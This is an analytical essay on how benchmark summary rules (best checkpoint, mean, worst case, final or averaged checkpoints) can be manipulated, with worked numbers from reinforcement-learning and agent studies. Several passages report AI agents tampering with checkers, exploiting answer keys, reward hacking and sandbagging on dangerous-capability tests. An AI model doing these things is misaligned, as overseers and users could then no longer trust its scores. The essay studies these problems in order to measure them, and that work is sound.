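# Which summary of an AI system's test results is hardest to game

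## What a score summarises and who can move it

Developers, researchers and regulators use benchmarks to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents a task or ability, with the result usually given as a single number. A lot of money and some law now depend on these numbers. By one estimate the paper cites, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on one test, ARC-AGI. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. John Pavlus, introducing an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), wrote that benchmarks rule AI as well as measure it.

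A single score summarises many separate results, and somebody has to choose the rule for doing so, called the summary or aggregation rule. Common choices are the last result, the best, the average and the worst. Anyone who gains when the score changes has a reason to change it, and some rules make this much easier than others.

### The grid behind one number

Test results form a grid with up to five dimensions. The first is the task. The second is the attempt, because the system may try each task several times, and a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a task once and fail it the next time. The third is the seed, a starting number that controls the randomness in training, so the same recipe under two seeds yields two somewhat different models. The fourth is the checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The fifth is the variant, because developers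 often build several versions of a model before they release one.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, filled in a large part of such a grid. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, in which an AI agent must fix a real software problem and automated tests check the fix. They tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two randomness settings, running each combination ten times for a total of 60,000 attempts. Most papers report only one run. In this study, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations, and lowering the randomness setting to zero did not eliminate it.

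*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one unchanged 95-task setup on LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%. Part of that spread comes from the agent and part from the grader, which is also an AI model and gives varying verdicts.

### Six summaries of five checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests five checkpoints of one model, in order, and they score 50, 58, 62, 54 and 51. The table gives six ways to report these scores. Its last two columns show what happens if the third checkpoint cheats and scores 90, or deliberately fails and scores 0.

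| Summary | Rule | As measured | Third score at 90 | Third score at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final score | Take the last checkpoint | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Best-of-n | Take the highest | 62 | 90 | 58 |
| Mean | Add up and divide by five | 55 | 60.6 | 42.6 |
| Worst-case score | Take the lowest | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Time-averaged score | Average the last three | 55.7 | 65 | 35 |
| Median | Take the middle value by size | 54 | 54 | 51 |

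The cheat raises the best score by 28 points, while the deliberate failure lowers it by only 4. The cheat doesn't change the worst score, but the failure reduces it to zero. The average over the last three checkpoints moves more than the mean of all five because each result counts for a third of it instead of a fifth. The final score is unchanged in both columns only because the tampering hit the third checkpoint. If it had hit the fifth, the final score would have moved by the full amount.

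Four of these rules belong to a family that Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe in *Position*. Each rule sorts the scores from high to low and takes a weighted average. The best puts all the weight on the top score, the mean weights every score equally, the median puts its weight in the middle, and the worst puts all the weight on the bottom score. A single "pessimism" setting runs from 0 at the best, through 0.5 at the mean, to 1 at the worst. The final score and the time-averaged score fall outside the family because they weight scores by their date in training, regardless of their value. I think this difference matters because luck can't affect which checkpoint counts when a rule picks by date.

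Other summaries combine results across the tasks and attempts in the grid. For coding agents the usual figure is pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If an agent succeeds in c of m recorded attempts at a task, the estimate of pass@k for that task is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(m, k). For a task that the agent solves in 5 of 10 attempts, pass@1 is 50%, pass@5 is 99.6% and pass^5 is 0.4%. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested scored 34.4% on pass@1, 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5.

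Leaderboards that cover many tasks sometimes use the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over tasks. A model that matches or beats three of four rivals on one task and one of four on another has a mean win rate of 50%, whatever the margins. The worst case also has softer versions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes one for changes in score, which averages the changes over the worst-hit test items, with the share of items to include, such as a tenth, chosen beforehand.

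The same work illustrates how much an average can hide. In an experiment that added irrelevant context to test questions, the median shift in a model's average score was 0.0068 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median for movement on individual questions was ten times as large, at 0.0678, because gains and losses cancelled out in the average. A best score can hide inconsistency. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen could not repeat it. The choice of summary can also change which models rank highest. When Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models on ten public tests, the top five by mean and the top five by weakest score had no model in common.

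### Two movers, two directions

The developer decides what to run and what to publish. It can test twenty variants and report only one, stop training when the score happens to be high, or train the model on the test questions. The system produces the individual results, and an agent can raise them by finding the answer key or tampering with the checker. It can do this without any larger goal, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

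The distinction between gaming by the developer and gaming by the system is not perfectly clean, because a system can also use best-of-n, a developer's trick. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which examines the records of AI agents working on research tasks, OpenAI's GPT models rarely broke the rules, but in three of their four violations the agent reran one recipe with other seeds and kept the best-scoring result.

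On leaderboards and in training, the developer and the system both gain from a higher score. On tests for dangerous capabilities, a model may need a low score to be released, so the developer can gain by running weak tests and the system by sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability. A summary that is hard to manipulate in one direction can be easy to manipulate in the other.

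### What a move costs

One way to compare the rules is to count how many individual results must change before the reported number reaches a target. The table gives these counts for the five checkpoints, with targets of 60 or more and 45 or less on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Summary | Results to change to reach 60 | Results to change to fall to 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final score | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-n | 0 | 5 |
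| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case score | 4 | 1 |
| Time-averaged score | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

No rule is the hardest to move in both columns. The mean looks easy to move here mostly because there are only five results. On 500 tasks that an agent either solves or fails, raising the mean by 5 points requires solving 25 more tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for leaderboards, the smallest number of datasets that a developer must train on to put its model in first place.

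Counting changed results doesn't account for a developer who changes none of them and just runs more tests. In that case, the effort needed to move a score is measured by the number of extra runs. An extra run can raise the best score but never lower it, and can lower the worst score but never raise it. Extra runs don't systematically raise or lower the mean, as long as the developer publishes every run. But a developer can also compute the mean for each of ten variants and publish only the highest, which is best-of-n selection applied to means instead of single runs.

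### How much luck is in the best of n

Suppose n versions of a model are equally good, and each gets one noisy measurement. The errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, with a typical size of one standard error. If F(x) is the chance that one measurement falls below x, the chance that all n do is F(x) to the power n. This is also the chance that the highest score falls below x, and it shrinks as n grows, so the highest score tends to rise. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces figures that James Smith and Robert Winkler published in 2006. On average, the highest measurement overstates the truth by 0.85 standard errors for n = 3, 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.54 for n = 10. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.25 for n = 50 and 2.75 for n = 200.

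The overstatement, or selection bias, grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln n, where n is the number of runs and ln is the natural logarithm. For small n, this formula is only a loose upper bound. It gives 2.15 standard errors for n = 10, where the true figure is 1.54. Because the growth slows as n rises, most of the gain comes from the first few extra runs, and going from 50 runs to 200 adds only half a standard error.

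The five checkpoints' scores have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 5. Five measurements of one unchanging model with the same mean and noise would have an expected maximum of about 60.8, so the third checkpoint's score of 62 is hardly evidence that it was better than the others.

Real runs roughly follow the formula. For the agent with a pass@1 of 34.4%, the run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points predicts a best of ten near 36.7%, and its best run reached 37.0%. The 23 LiveMCPBench runs fit less well. Their best was 7.4 points above the mean, where the formula predicts about 10, and their worst was 11.5 below. The bias also shrinks when the versions' errors rise and fall together, and when the versions differ in quality, because the best version then gets the highest score more often.

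### Where the positions part

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A test score that tracked ability when nobody had a stake in it can stop doing so once it becomes a target.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and most of the arguments about summaries can be sorted by two of them. In the "regressional" kind, the score is an imperfect measure of ability, so picking the highest score also selects for lucky error. In the "adversarial" kind, something manipulates the score on purpose.

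In practice, the size of the lucky error depends heavily on the size of the test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. They then checked the rewrites they kept on 600 questions not used in the selection. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Defenders of best-of-n can fairly cite the result for the larger test, but critics can object to the number of tries. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, before it released Llama 4.

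Larger tests and more averaging do little to protect a score from manipulation. If an agent cheats on every attempt, its best, mean and worst scores all rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out adversarial manipulation because the models of the time were too weak to attempt it.

*CheatBench* (2026), which plants opportunities to cheat in agents' tasks, found that current frontier models still take them at a high rate. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, counts it as reward hacking when an agent pursues the measured score without doing the intended work, and its reviewers checked every trial for attempts. How much the choice of summary can achieve depends on whether the individual results can be trusted.

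People also disagree about whether a system's score is more likely to be pushed up or down. Someone worried about inflated leaderboards will want a rule that gives little weight to one freak success, and may prefer to use the worst score. Someone testing whether a model can help build a weapon will worry that the score has been pushed down. In that test, a single real success is informative even among many failures, because the failures may be staged.

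Who chooses the summary rule, and when, also matters. Gilda and Gilda object less to the mean than to its use as an unstated default, and want evaluators to declare their choice openly. That declaration would be worth little if it came after the results. A developer who has already seen the five checkpoint scores can report 51, 54, 55, 55.7 or 62, each using a recognised summary method, or average checkpoints two to four and report 58, without altering a result or doing another run.

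## The case for reporting the best result

Suppose the developer whose five checkpoints scored 50, 58, 62, 54 and 51 reports 62. The developer can release the third checkpoint and delete the other four, so the best score describes the product rather than the last checkpoint, which nobody will use.

### Saving the best copy

This defence works best in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, because performance often falls and recovers during training. Researchers call the system's rule for choosing actions its policy, and every update produces a new one. In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) criticised a summary they called the final metric, which averages 100 test episodes spread over the last ten policies. They argued that when progress is unstable, the last policies may not be the best, and that an average over several different policies doesn't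 mean much. They preferred an "absolute metric", which takes the best policy found at any point in training and averages its results over 100 test episodes.

They reported both metrics for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and averaged them over 20 seeds. In the table, DDPG is a standard learning algorithm, GEP is a search that tries many varied policies and stores them all, and GEP-PG runs GEP first and then trains DDPG on the data GEP collected.

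| Method | Final metric | Absolute metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG, noise on actions | 3596 | 3943 |
| DDPG, noise on parameters | 4961 | 5445 |
| GEP-PG, noise on actions | 4521 | 5033 |
| GEP-PG, noise on parameters | 5740 | 6118 |
| GEP alone | 2105 | 2140 |

For the four methods that use DDPG, the absolute metric is 7% to 11% higher than the final metric. For GEP the difference is under 2%, which makes sense because GEP stores its policies and can't lose a good one. The five methods rank in the same order under both metrics.

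The absolute metric also retests the best policy, which a plain best-of-n does not. Colas and colleagues tested the current policy on 10 episodes at regular intervals, then tested the best one on 100. A policy that scored best through luck is unlikely to be as lucky again, so the second test largely removes the selection bias of the first. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) used the same procedure, with 20 tests during training and 1,280 episodes for the best policy.

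In *Goal-Conditioned Predictive Coding for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported the best evaluation among the last five checkpoints without retesting that checkpoint. They had found that the final checkpoint's score could vary widely with a different seed or a small change in the number of training steps, and that the best of five was steadier. They acknowledged that their rule sometimes gave higher scores than earlier papers had reported.

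On Zeng and colleagues' maze tasks, each evaluation is a success rate over 100 attempts, so a policy that succeeds 75% of the time has a standard error of about 4.3 points. If the last five checkpoints are equally good, the best of their scores overstates the true success rate by 1.16 standard errors on average, or roughly 5 points. Averaging over five seeds, as they did, doesn't remove this bias, because every seed's score is inflated in the same way. They reran most rival methods under the same best-of-five rule, which gives those methods the same advantage. But they copied a few scores from the original papers, including 74.0 for a method called TAP on an older version of a large maze where their own method scored 78.2. Unless TAP's score was selected in a similar way, taking the best of five checkpoints could by itself account for that 4.2-point lead.

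Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a developer loses by keeping the last policy. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds each, and estimated the true quality of every policy from 500 episodes. They then compared three ways to choose a policy: keep the last, keep the one with the highest rewards during training, or keep the one that did best in separate test episodes, which added about a fifth to the computation needed for training.

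The last policy was usually decent. For the median seed, it reached at least three-quarters of the distance from the run's worst policy to its best in 20 of 21 combinations of task and training stage. Choosing a policy by separate tests did better, especially after a decline. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured decline as the drop from the best policy to the last, divided by the gap between the best and the run's average so far. Leaving out ties, the policy chosen by separate tests beat the last one in 66% of cases when the decline was below a quarter, 95% when it was between a quarter and three-quarters, and 100% when it was larger. Choosing by training rewards did worse, beating the last policy in only 44%, 61% and 80% of cases in the same three groups. Most of the benefit therefore came from testing the policies separately, and a developer who takes the maximum of the scores already available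 will get much less of it.

Another argument for the best result, which doesn't depend on deployment, is that it can show what a system is able to do. If an agent solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts and someone can easily check the solution, the 49 failures waste only time and money, and a mean success rate of 2% gives a poor idea of how useful the agent is. Testers of dangerous capabilities reason the same way. The success has to be genuine, though, because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question proves very little.

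Both arguments concern one particular model. They are weaker as a defence of the method that produced it, because a lab that repeats the training may get a different result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) objects that testing only the best policy ignores the stability of learning, which is one reason some researchers prefer a final-checkpoint rule.

### More tries give a higher maximum

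Retesting corrects for luck but not for differences in effort. A developer who tries 50 training setups will usually find a better model than one who tries five, and that model will still be better on the retest. This is harmless when choosing which model to use, but when comparing methods, a table of best scores may only show who did more tuning. Private testing of variants on Chatbot Arena raises a similar problem.

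*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed publishing a curve instead of a single best score. The curve shows the best score a developer should expect after one training run, two runs and so on. Each run uses randomly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer fixes before training.

Let F(v) be the chance that one try scores v or less. As with repeated noisy measurements, the chance that the best of n independent tries scores v or less is F(v) to the power n. Subtracting the chance that all n tries fall strictly below v leaves the chance that the best is exactly v. Multiplying each possible score by its chance and adding up gives the expected maximum:

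E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(score ≤ v)^n − P(score < v)^n)

For n = 1 this is the ordinary mean.

Suppose a steady method scores 70 or 72 with equal probability, while an erratic method scores 80 with probability 0.2 and 60 otherwise. The erratic method's best score in n tries is 60 only if every try scores 60, which has probability 0.8^n, so its expected best score is 80 − 20 × 0.8^n. The steady method's expected best score is 72 − 2 × 0.5^n.

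| Tries | Steady method | Erratic method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 77.9 |

The steady method does better with four tries or fewer, and the erratic one with five or more. If a paper reported only the best of ten tries, the erratic method would probably look far better, and a reader who could run only three would choose the wrong one.

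Card and colleagues found real comparisons in which the better system depended on how many tries each one got. They trained two classifiers 50 times each to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected accuracy below about 10 tries, and a convolutional neural network had it above that. Their best results were close, at 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Counting tries rather than computing time also favored the network, because each of its training runs took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. In another experiment, they compared three ways of representing words for a classifier. One was best with less than two hours of computing, another between about six hours and a day, and the third at ten days.

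The curve needs no extra training, because it reuses tries the developer has already made. But most papers at the time didn't report enough for readers to draw one. Card and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that only 10% gave the number of tries and only 8% gave the range of settings searched.

They also gave a rule for comparing models whose budgets differ. If the model with the smaller budget wins, more tuning for that model would not change the conclusion. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the model, the budget or both.

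### Estimating the curve

In practice nobody knows F, so Card and colleagues replaced it with the share of the developer's actual tries that scored v or less. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that for more than one try this makes the estimate too low on average. The formula in effect draws n scores from the list with replacement, so it can draw the same score twice, and a repeat adds no new chance of a high result. Suppose three tries scored 60, 70 and 80. Drawing two with replacement gives nine equally likely pairs, whose best scores average 74.4. If the two tries must be different, the average is 76.7. Tang and colleagues' own estimator uses only sets of different tries, which removes the bias.

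In their simulation, with 25 tries for each of two document classifiers, the bias in the original formula on average put the wrong one ahead at budgets of 20 to 25. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data. At a budget of 20 tries, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted that the formula from their 2019 paper was biased but still recommended it. An unbiased estimator can be far off in any single case. For the scores 60, 70 and 80, the unbiased estimate for three tries is 80, which depends entirely on the top score. The original formula puts some weight on all three scores and gives 76.7. In their simulations, the original formula had the smallest average squared error of three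 estimators. They also drew samples of 15 to 30 tries from 100 real tries for each of two text classifiers, and the unbiased estimator picked the worse classifier more often than the original formula did.

Neither formula can make up for too few tries. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two types of neural network using two samples of 25 tries. In the first sample, one network overtook the other after 13 or 20 tries, depending on the formula, but in the second it never did. They recommend plotting the median best score with a confidence band around it. For the steady and erratic methods, the median would move the swap from five tries to four. Lourie, Cho and He also estimate that bounding the curve for the first k tries with 80% confidence takes about 6.25 times k tries, or more than 60 for a ten-try curve. That is practical for small classifiers, but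 hardly for a large model that a lab trains only once or twice.

### What the developer still controls

Readers of the curve have to trust the developer's account of how many tries it ran and what range of settings it searched. A developer can run 200 tries, see where the good settings are, narrow the range and then publish a curve from 20 fresh tries inside it. Suppose the developer of the erratic method drops three-quarters of the settings that score 60. A try now succeeds half the time, the expected best after n tries becomes 80 − 20 × 0.5^n, and the same method takes the lead at two tries instead of five.

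Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that any model will tune quickly if the search space is small enough. Card and colleagues doubted that there is a simple way to make such comparisons fair, because nobody can measure how much past experience shaped the usual ranges for a popular model. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial remedy. It compares optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, and treats the search range as part of the optimizer, keeping it the same for every task. This stops a designer from fitting the range to each test, but the designer can still work out a good general range in private, so tuning curves protect readers from careless comparisons much better than from dishonest ones.

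### Effort settings and harnesses in 2026 launch tables

Companies have the same freedom in the tables they publish when they launch a language model. One choice is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, have five effort levels and can run parallel subagents, which are copies of the model that work at the same time. Another choice is the scaffold, also called the harness, which sets the model's prompts, tools, time limits and retries.

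Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models, dated June 9, originally gave "max effort" as the level at which Fable 5 "performed best" on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending business. Two days after publication, the company corrected this to "high effort". The correction implies that Anthropic had compared several effort levels and that the highest did not score best. A company that tests five levels and publishes only the top score is reporting the best of five results. Anthropic at least named the level, so readers can take it into account.

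A win at reduced effort is more convincing. On its launch page, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 scored highest among frontier models on the coding test FrontierCode "even at medium effort". By Card and colleagues' rule, that result holds if the rival models used at least as much effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page from September 2026, gives both score and time for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes on each task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and reached only 65.7%. OpenAI also announced a 1.9-fold speed-up on another test, but this came from the new model and an updated harness together, so readers can't tell how much the model contributed.

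Parallel attempts make it hard to say what counts as one try. If five copies of a model attempt a task and the system itself chooses which answer to submit, that is one attempt by a more expensive system, which a customer could also buy. If the company uses the answer key to pick the winner, the result is pass@5, and customers can't reproduce it on their own problems unless they can check the answers.

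Comparisons between companies are harder still. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined four launches from one week in September. On the coding test DeepSWE, the published scores were 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores don't form a single leaderboard, because the companies used different setups and disclosed them only in part. Marie doesn't object to copying a rival's published score if the protocol is the same, but a company may search for the best configuration of its own new model and compare the result with older or lower-effort scores for its rivals. The four DeepSWE scores span 8 points, and Marie notes that researchers once raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points with a better harness, without changing the model.

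The discrepancies don't all favour the company that published the table. Meta's table gave Anthropic's Opus 5 a score of 68.3% on OSWorld 2.0, while Anthropic reported 75.4%. But on AutomationBench, Meta's figure for Opus 5 was 50.3% and Anthropic's was 26.9%. This looks more like a difference in test conditions than a consistent effort to make rivals look bad. A company's score for its own model can also differ widely from an outside score. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving problems in unfamiliar environments, but the people who run the test reported 63%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

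The argument from deployment helps show which of these best scores are fair. If customers can choose the highest effort level and use the same harness, the score describes a system they can pay to use. It doesn't if the company used a private harness or a version that most customers can't get. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduced Anthropic's launch table from June. Asterisks in the table mark the tests where Fable 5, the public version, scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 because its safeguards had sent some requests to an older model. Someone deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 needs its lower scores on those tests.

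## The case for a fixed checkpoint or an average over training

Developers who report the best checkpoint choose it after seeing the scores. They can remove that choice by announcing, before training starts, how long training will last and which checkpoints will count. They then report either the last checkpoint's score or an average over a fixed stretch of training. Both of these scores also drop when a method learns well and then forgets, while the best checkpoint's score does not.

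### Averages at set points in training

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* makes one version of this proposal for a collection of 60 Atari games that researchers use to test learning agents. It recommends reporting an agent's average score over its last k training episodes, both at the end of training and at earlier points. (An episode is usually one full game.) The paper's own results average the last 100 episodes before the agent reaches 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. Playing 200 million frames would take about 38 days at normal speed, so the earlier points also help labs that lack the resources for the full run.

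These episodes come from training itself. If agents were instead tested separately after training, an agent could explore and play badly throughout training, then switch to its best play once the test began. The proposal is meant for agents that should keep improving as they gain experience, so it scores them while they learn.

The game Centipede shows why the average should cover only the end of training. A linear method with hand-designed features reached a high score early and then lost the skill. DQN, a neural network method, never scored as high but was steadier. The linear method has the higher best score. It also has the larger area under the learning curve, which amounts to an average over all of training, because it played well for much of that time. An average over only the last episodes reflects its collapse.

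Fixing the length of training means choosing a unit to measure it in. Early Atari studies trained every agent for the same number of episodes, but in many games a better player survives longer, so the agents that learned fastest also got the most practice. Counting frames instead gives every agent the same amount of practice.

The case for the Atari proposal is based on stability and continued learning. Two robotics papers from 2026 add that a rule fixed in advance leaves the researcher nothing to choose afterwards.

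### How much of a peak is luck

In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to do household tasks such as moving plates and closing a dishwasher. They tested about 20 checkpoints from each training run, using 100 episodes per checkpoint, and reported the mean of the last five checkpoints. They also reported the result from each run's best checkpoint. The table gives averages over nine tasks, with three runs per task. ACT and DP learn by imitating human demonstrations, while CQN-AS and DEAS combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

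| Method | Best checkpoint | Last five | Gap in points | Gap expected from luck alone | Gap without dishwasher closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | 74.0 | 67.9 | 6.1 | 4.4 to 7.0 | 6.0 |
| DP | 61.1 | 55.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 to 6.5 | 5.0 |
| CQN-AS | 59.0 | 50.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 to 6.7 | 7.0 |
| DEAS | 54.4 | 40.8 | 13.6 | 3.7 to 6.0 | 6.6 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to selection bias and real decline late in training, but they don't say how much each contributes. The last two columns roughly estimate this from their figures. A checkpoint with a true success rate of p, tested on 100 episodes, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100), or about 4.9 points when p is 60%. The low end of each range assumes that only the last five checkpoints are good enough to get the top score, which gives a selection bias of 1.16 standard errors, the same as on Zeng and colleagues' maze tasks.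 The high end assumes that all 20 checkpoints are equally good, which gives 1.87.

For ACT and DP, the actual gap falls inside the range, so luck could account for all of it. The ranges are probably a little high because every checkpoint faced the same 100 starting layouts on most tasks, so their errors are partly correlated. For CQN-AS and DEAS, the gap is too large for luck alone, and most of the excess comes from a single task. On dishwasher closing, the best checkpoints of the DEAS runs averaged 97.0% and the last five averaged 27.2%. Luck in the success counts could explain about 8 points of that difference, which leaves more than 60 points of real change.

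The decline may not be steady, however. Dishwasher closing always starts from the same position, so 100 episodes are closer to 100 repeats of one trial than to 100 different trials, and a small change in the policy can change most of the outcomes at once. Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 write three control programs for this task, of which two scored 0% and one scored 100%. The DEAS policies may likewise have switched between closing the door almost every time and almost never. Neither 97.0% nor 27.2% would then be much of a guide to how well the robot would close a dishwasher in a slightly different position.

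Retesting the best checkpoint, as the absolute metric requires, would show how much of the gap between its score and the mean of the last five checkpoints is luck. The drop from its first score to its second estimates the selection bias, and any remaining gap between the second score and that mean reflects a real difference in performance.

The choice of rule can also change which method looks better. On dishwasher closing, DEAS beats DP by 97.0% to 60.3% when each run is scored by its best checkpoint, but loses by 27.2% to 50.9% when it is scored by the average of its last five. On moving a single plate, ACT goes from leading DP by 70.0% to 67.3% to trailing by 60.1% to 61.7%, but this reversal means little because the standard error on DP's average is 4 points. Averaged over all nine tasks, the four methods rank in the same order under both rules.

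### The last checkpoint alone

Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, defend the simplest rule, which is to test the final policy. Their method uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without new trials. They argue that the last checkpoint is what the training procedure produces, and that testing it leaves no averaging window to choose. Averaging requires deciding how many checkpoints to include, how far apart to space them and how to weight them. They add that an average can hide a decline at the end of training.

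Two other methods, GFP and DriftQL, had reported averages over the checkpoints at 800,000, 900,000 and one million updates. Tarasov and Katzschmann therefore scored their own method both at the final checkpoint and by that average, on 50 simulated tasks with five seeds per task. It scored 75.0 at the final checkpoint and 73.1 by the average. Its lead over DriftQL doesn't depend on which score is used, since DriftQL's published average was 53.9.

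Just over half of the 2-point drop comes from one task, in which a simulated humanoid walks through a large maze. The final policy succeeded 86.0% of the time, but the average over the three checkpoints was 32.1%. If that average includes the same final score, the two earlier checkpoints averaged only about 5%. A run that stopped 100,000 or 200,000 updates sooner would probably have looked like a failure. More seeds would not have revealed the problem, because the five seeds agreed closely under both rules. Tarasov and Katzschmann point out that repeated runs measure how much runs differ from one another, not how much performance swings within a run.

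This example counts against their preference. An average can hide a late decline, although a single final score may reveal almost nothing about earlier results. Publishing both numbers for every task, as they did, lets readers see where the two differ.

Fixing the checkpoint also leaves other choices open, such as which configuration to use. Before the main experiments, Tarasov and Katzschmann tried about 600 configurations on six of the tasks, with one seed per task, and kept the one with the highest average. They disclosed this and reported separate results for the 40 tasks they hadn't used to choose any setting. On those tasks, their method averaged 74.1 and DriftQL averaged 54.2, so the search explains little of the lead.

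One way to average over training and still test a single usable policy is to average the network's weights instead of its scores. The policy that Tarasov and Katzschmann tested was a running average of this kind, which moved 0.5% of the way towards the newest weights at each step. It isn't clear that this helped, because the average score rose by 0.7% when they switched it off on six tasks.

### Choosing when to stop, and choosing the window

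All of this assumes that the developer fixed the length of training beforehand. The next table uses the same five checkpoints, which scored 50, 58, 62, 54 and 51, to show what happens if the developer can see the scores before deciding when training ended.

| What the developer chooses after seeing the scores | Final score | Average of the last three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51 | 55.7 |
| When training stopped | 62 | 58 |

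If the developer can choose when to stop training, they can make the final score equal the best score. Stopping after the third checkpoint also saves the compute needed to reach the last two. The three-checkpoint average changes by only 2.3 points, because no three checkpoints in a row were all good. But if the developer can also choose how many checkpoints to average, the second and third together give 60, and the third alone gives 62, the same as the best score.

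A developer can also keep training until a good score turns up. Suppose the scores scatter at random around 55 with a standard deviation of 5, and the developer wants to report 60. A single checkpoint reaches 60 about one time in six. The average of three checkpoints has a standard deviation of 2.9 and reaches 60 about one time in 24. The developer would then have to wait for about 70 checkpoints instead of six, or somewhat fewer if the groups of three overlap. In practice averaging protects less, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training and tend to score high or low together.

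Averaging also reduces the effect of cheating at a single checkpoint. But an agent that has learned to exploit the checker during training will usually keep doing so, and then every checkpoint in a late window has the same inflated score.

Custom limits the choice of stopping time to some extent. Atari researchers usually train for 200 million frames because the best-known DQN results used that number, and anyone who stopped at 170 million would have to explain why. But conventions can differ between methods on the same benchmark. On D4RL, another set of tasks, Tarasov and Katzschmann trained their own method for a million updates and gave some rivals 500,000, the number in those rivals' original papers. Using either number for every method would invite an objection, since a method tuned for a short run may do worse in a long one.

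The choice of window deserves the same scrutiny. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, trained language models to shop in a simulated online store, do household chores in a text game and solve box-pushing puzzles. Their method, RePro, has the model review each finished attempt and estimate its progress at every step. They reported the best checkpoint and also an average over a window of ten consecutive checkpoints. The window starts as the final ten and moves back one checkpoint at a time until its last score is no more than 2% below the mean of the other nine.

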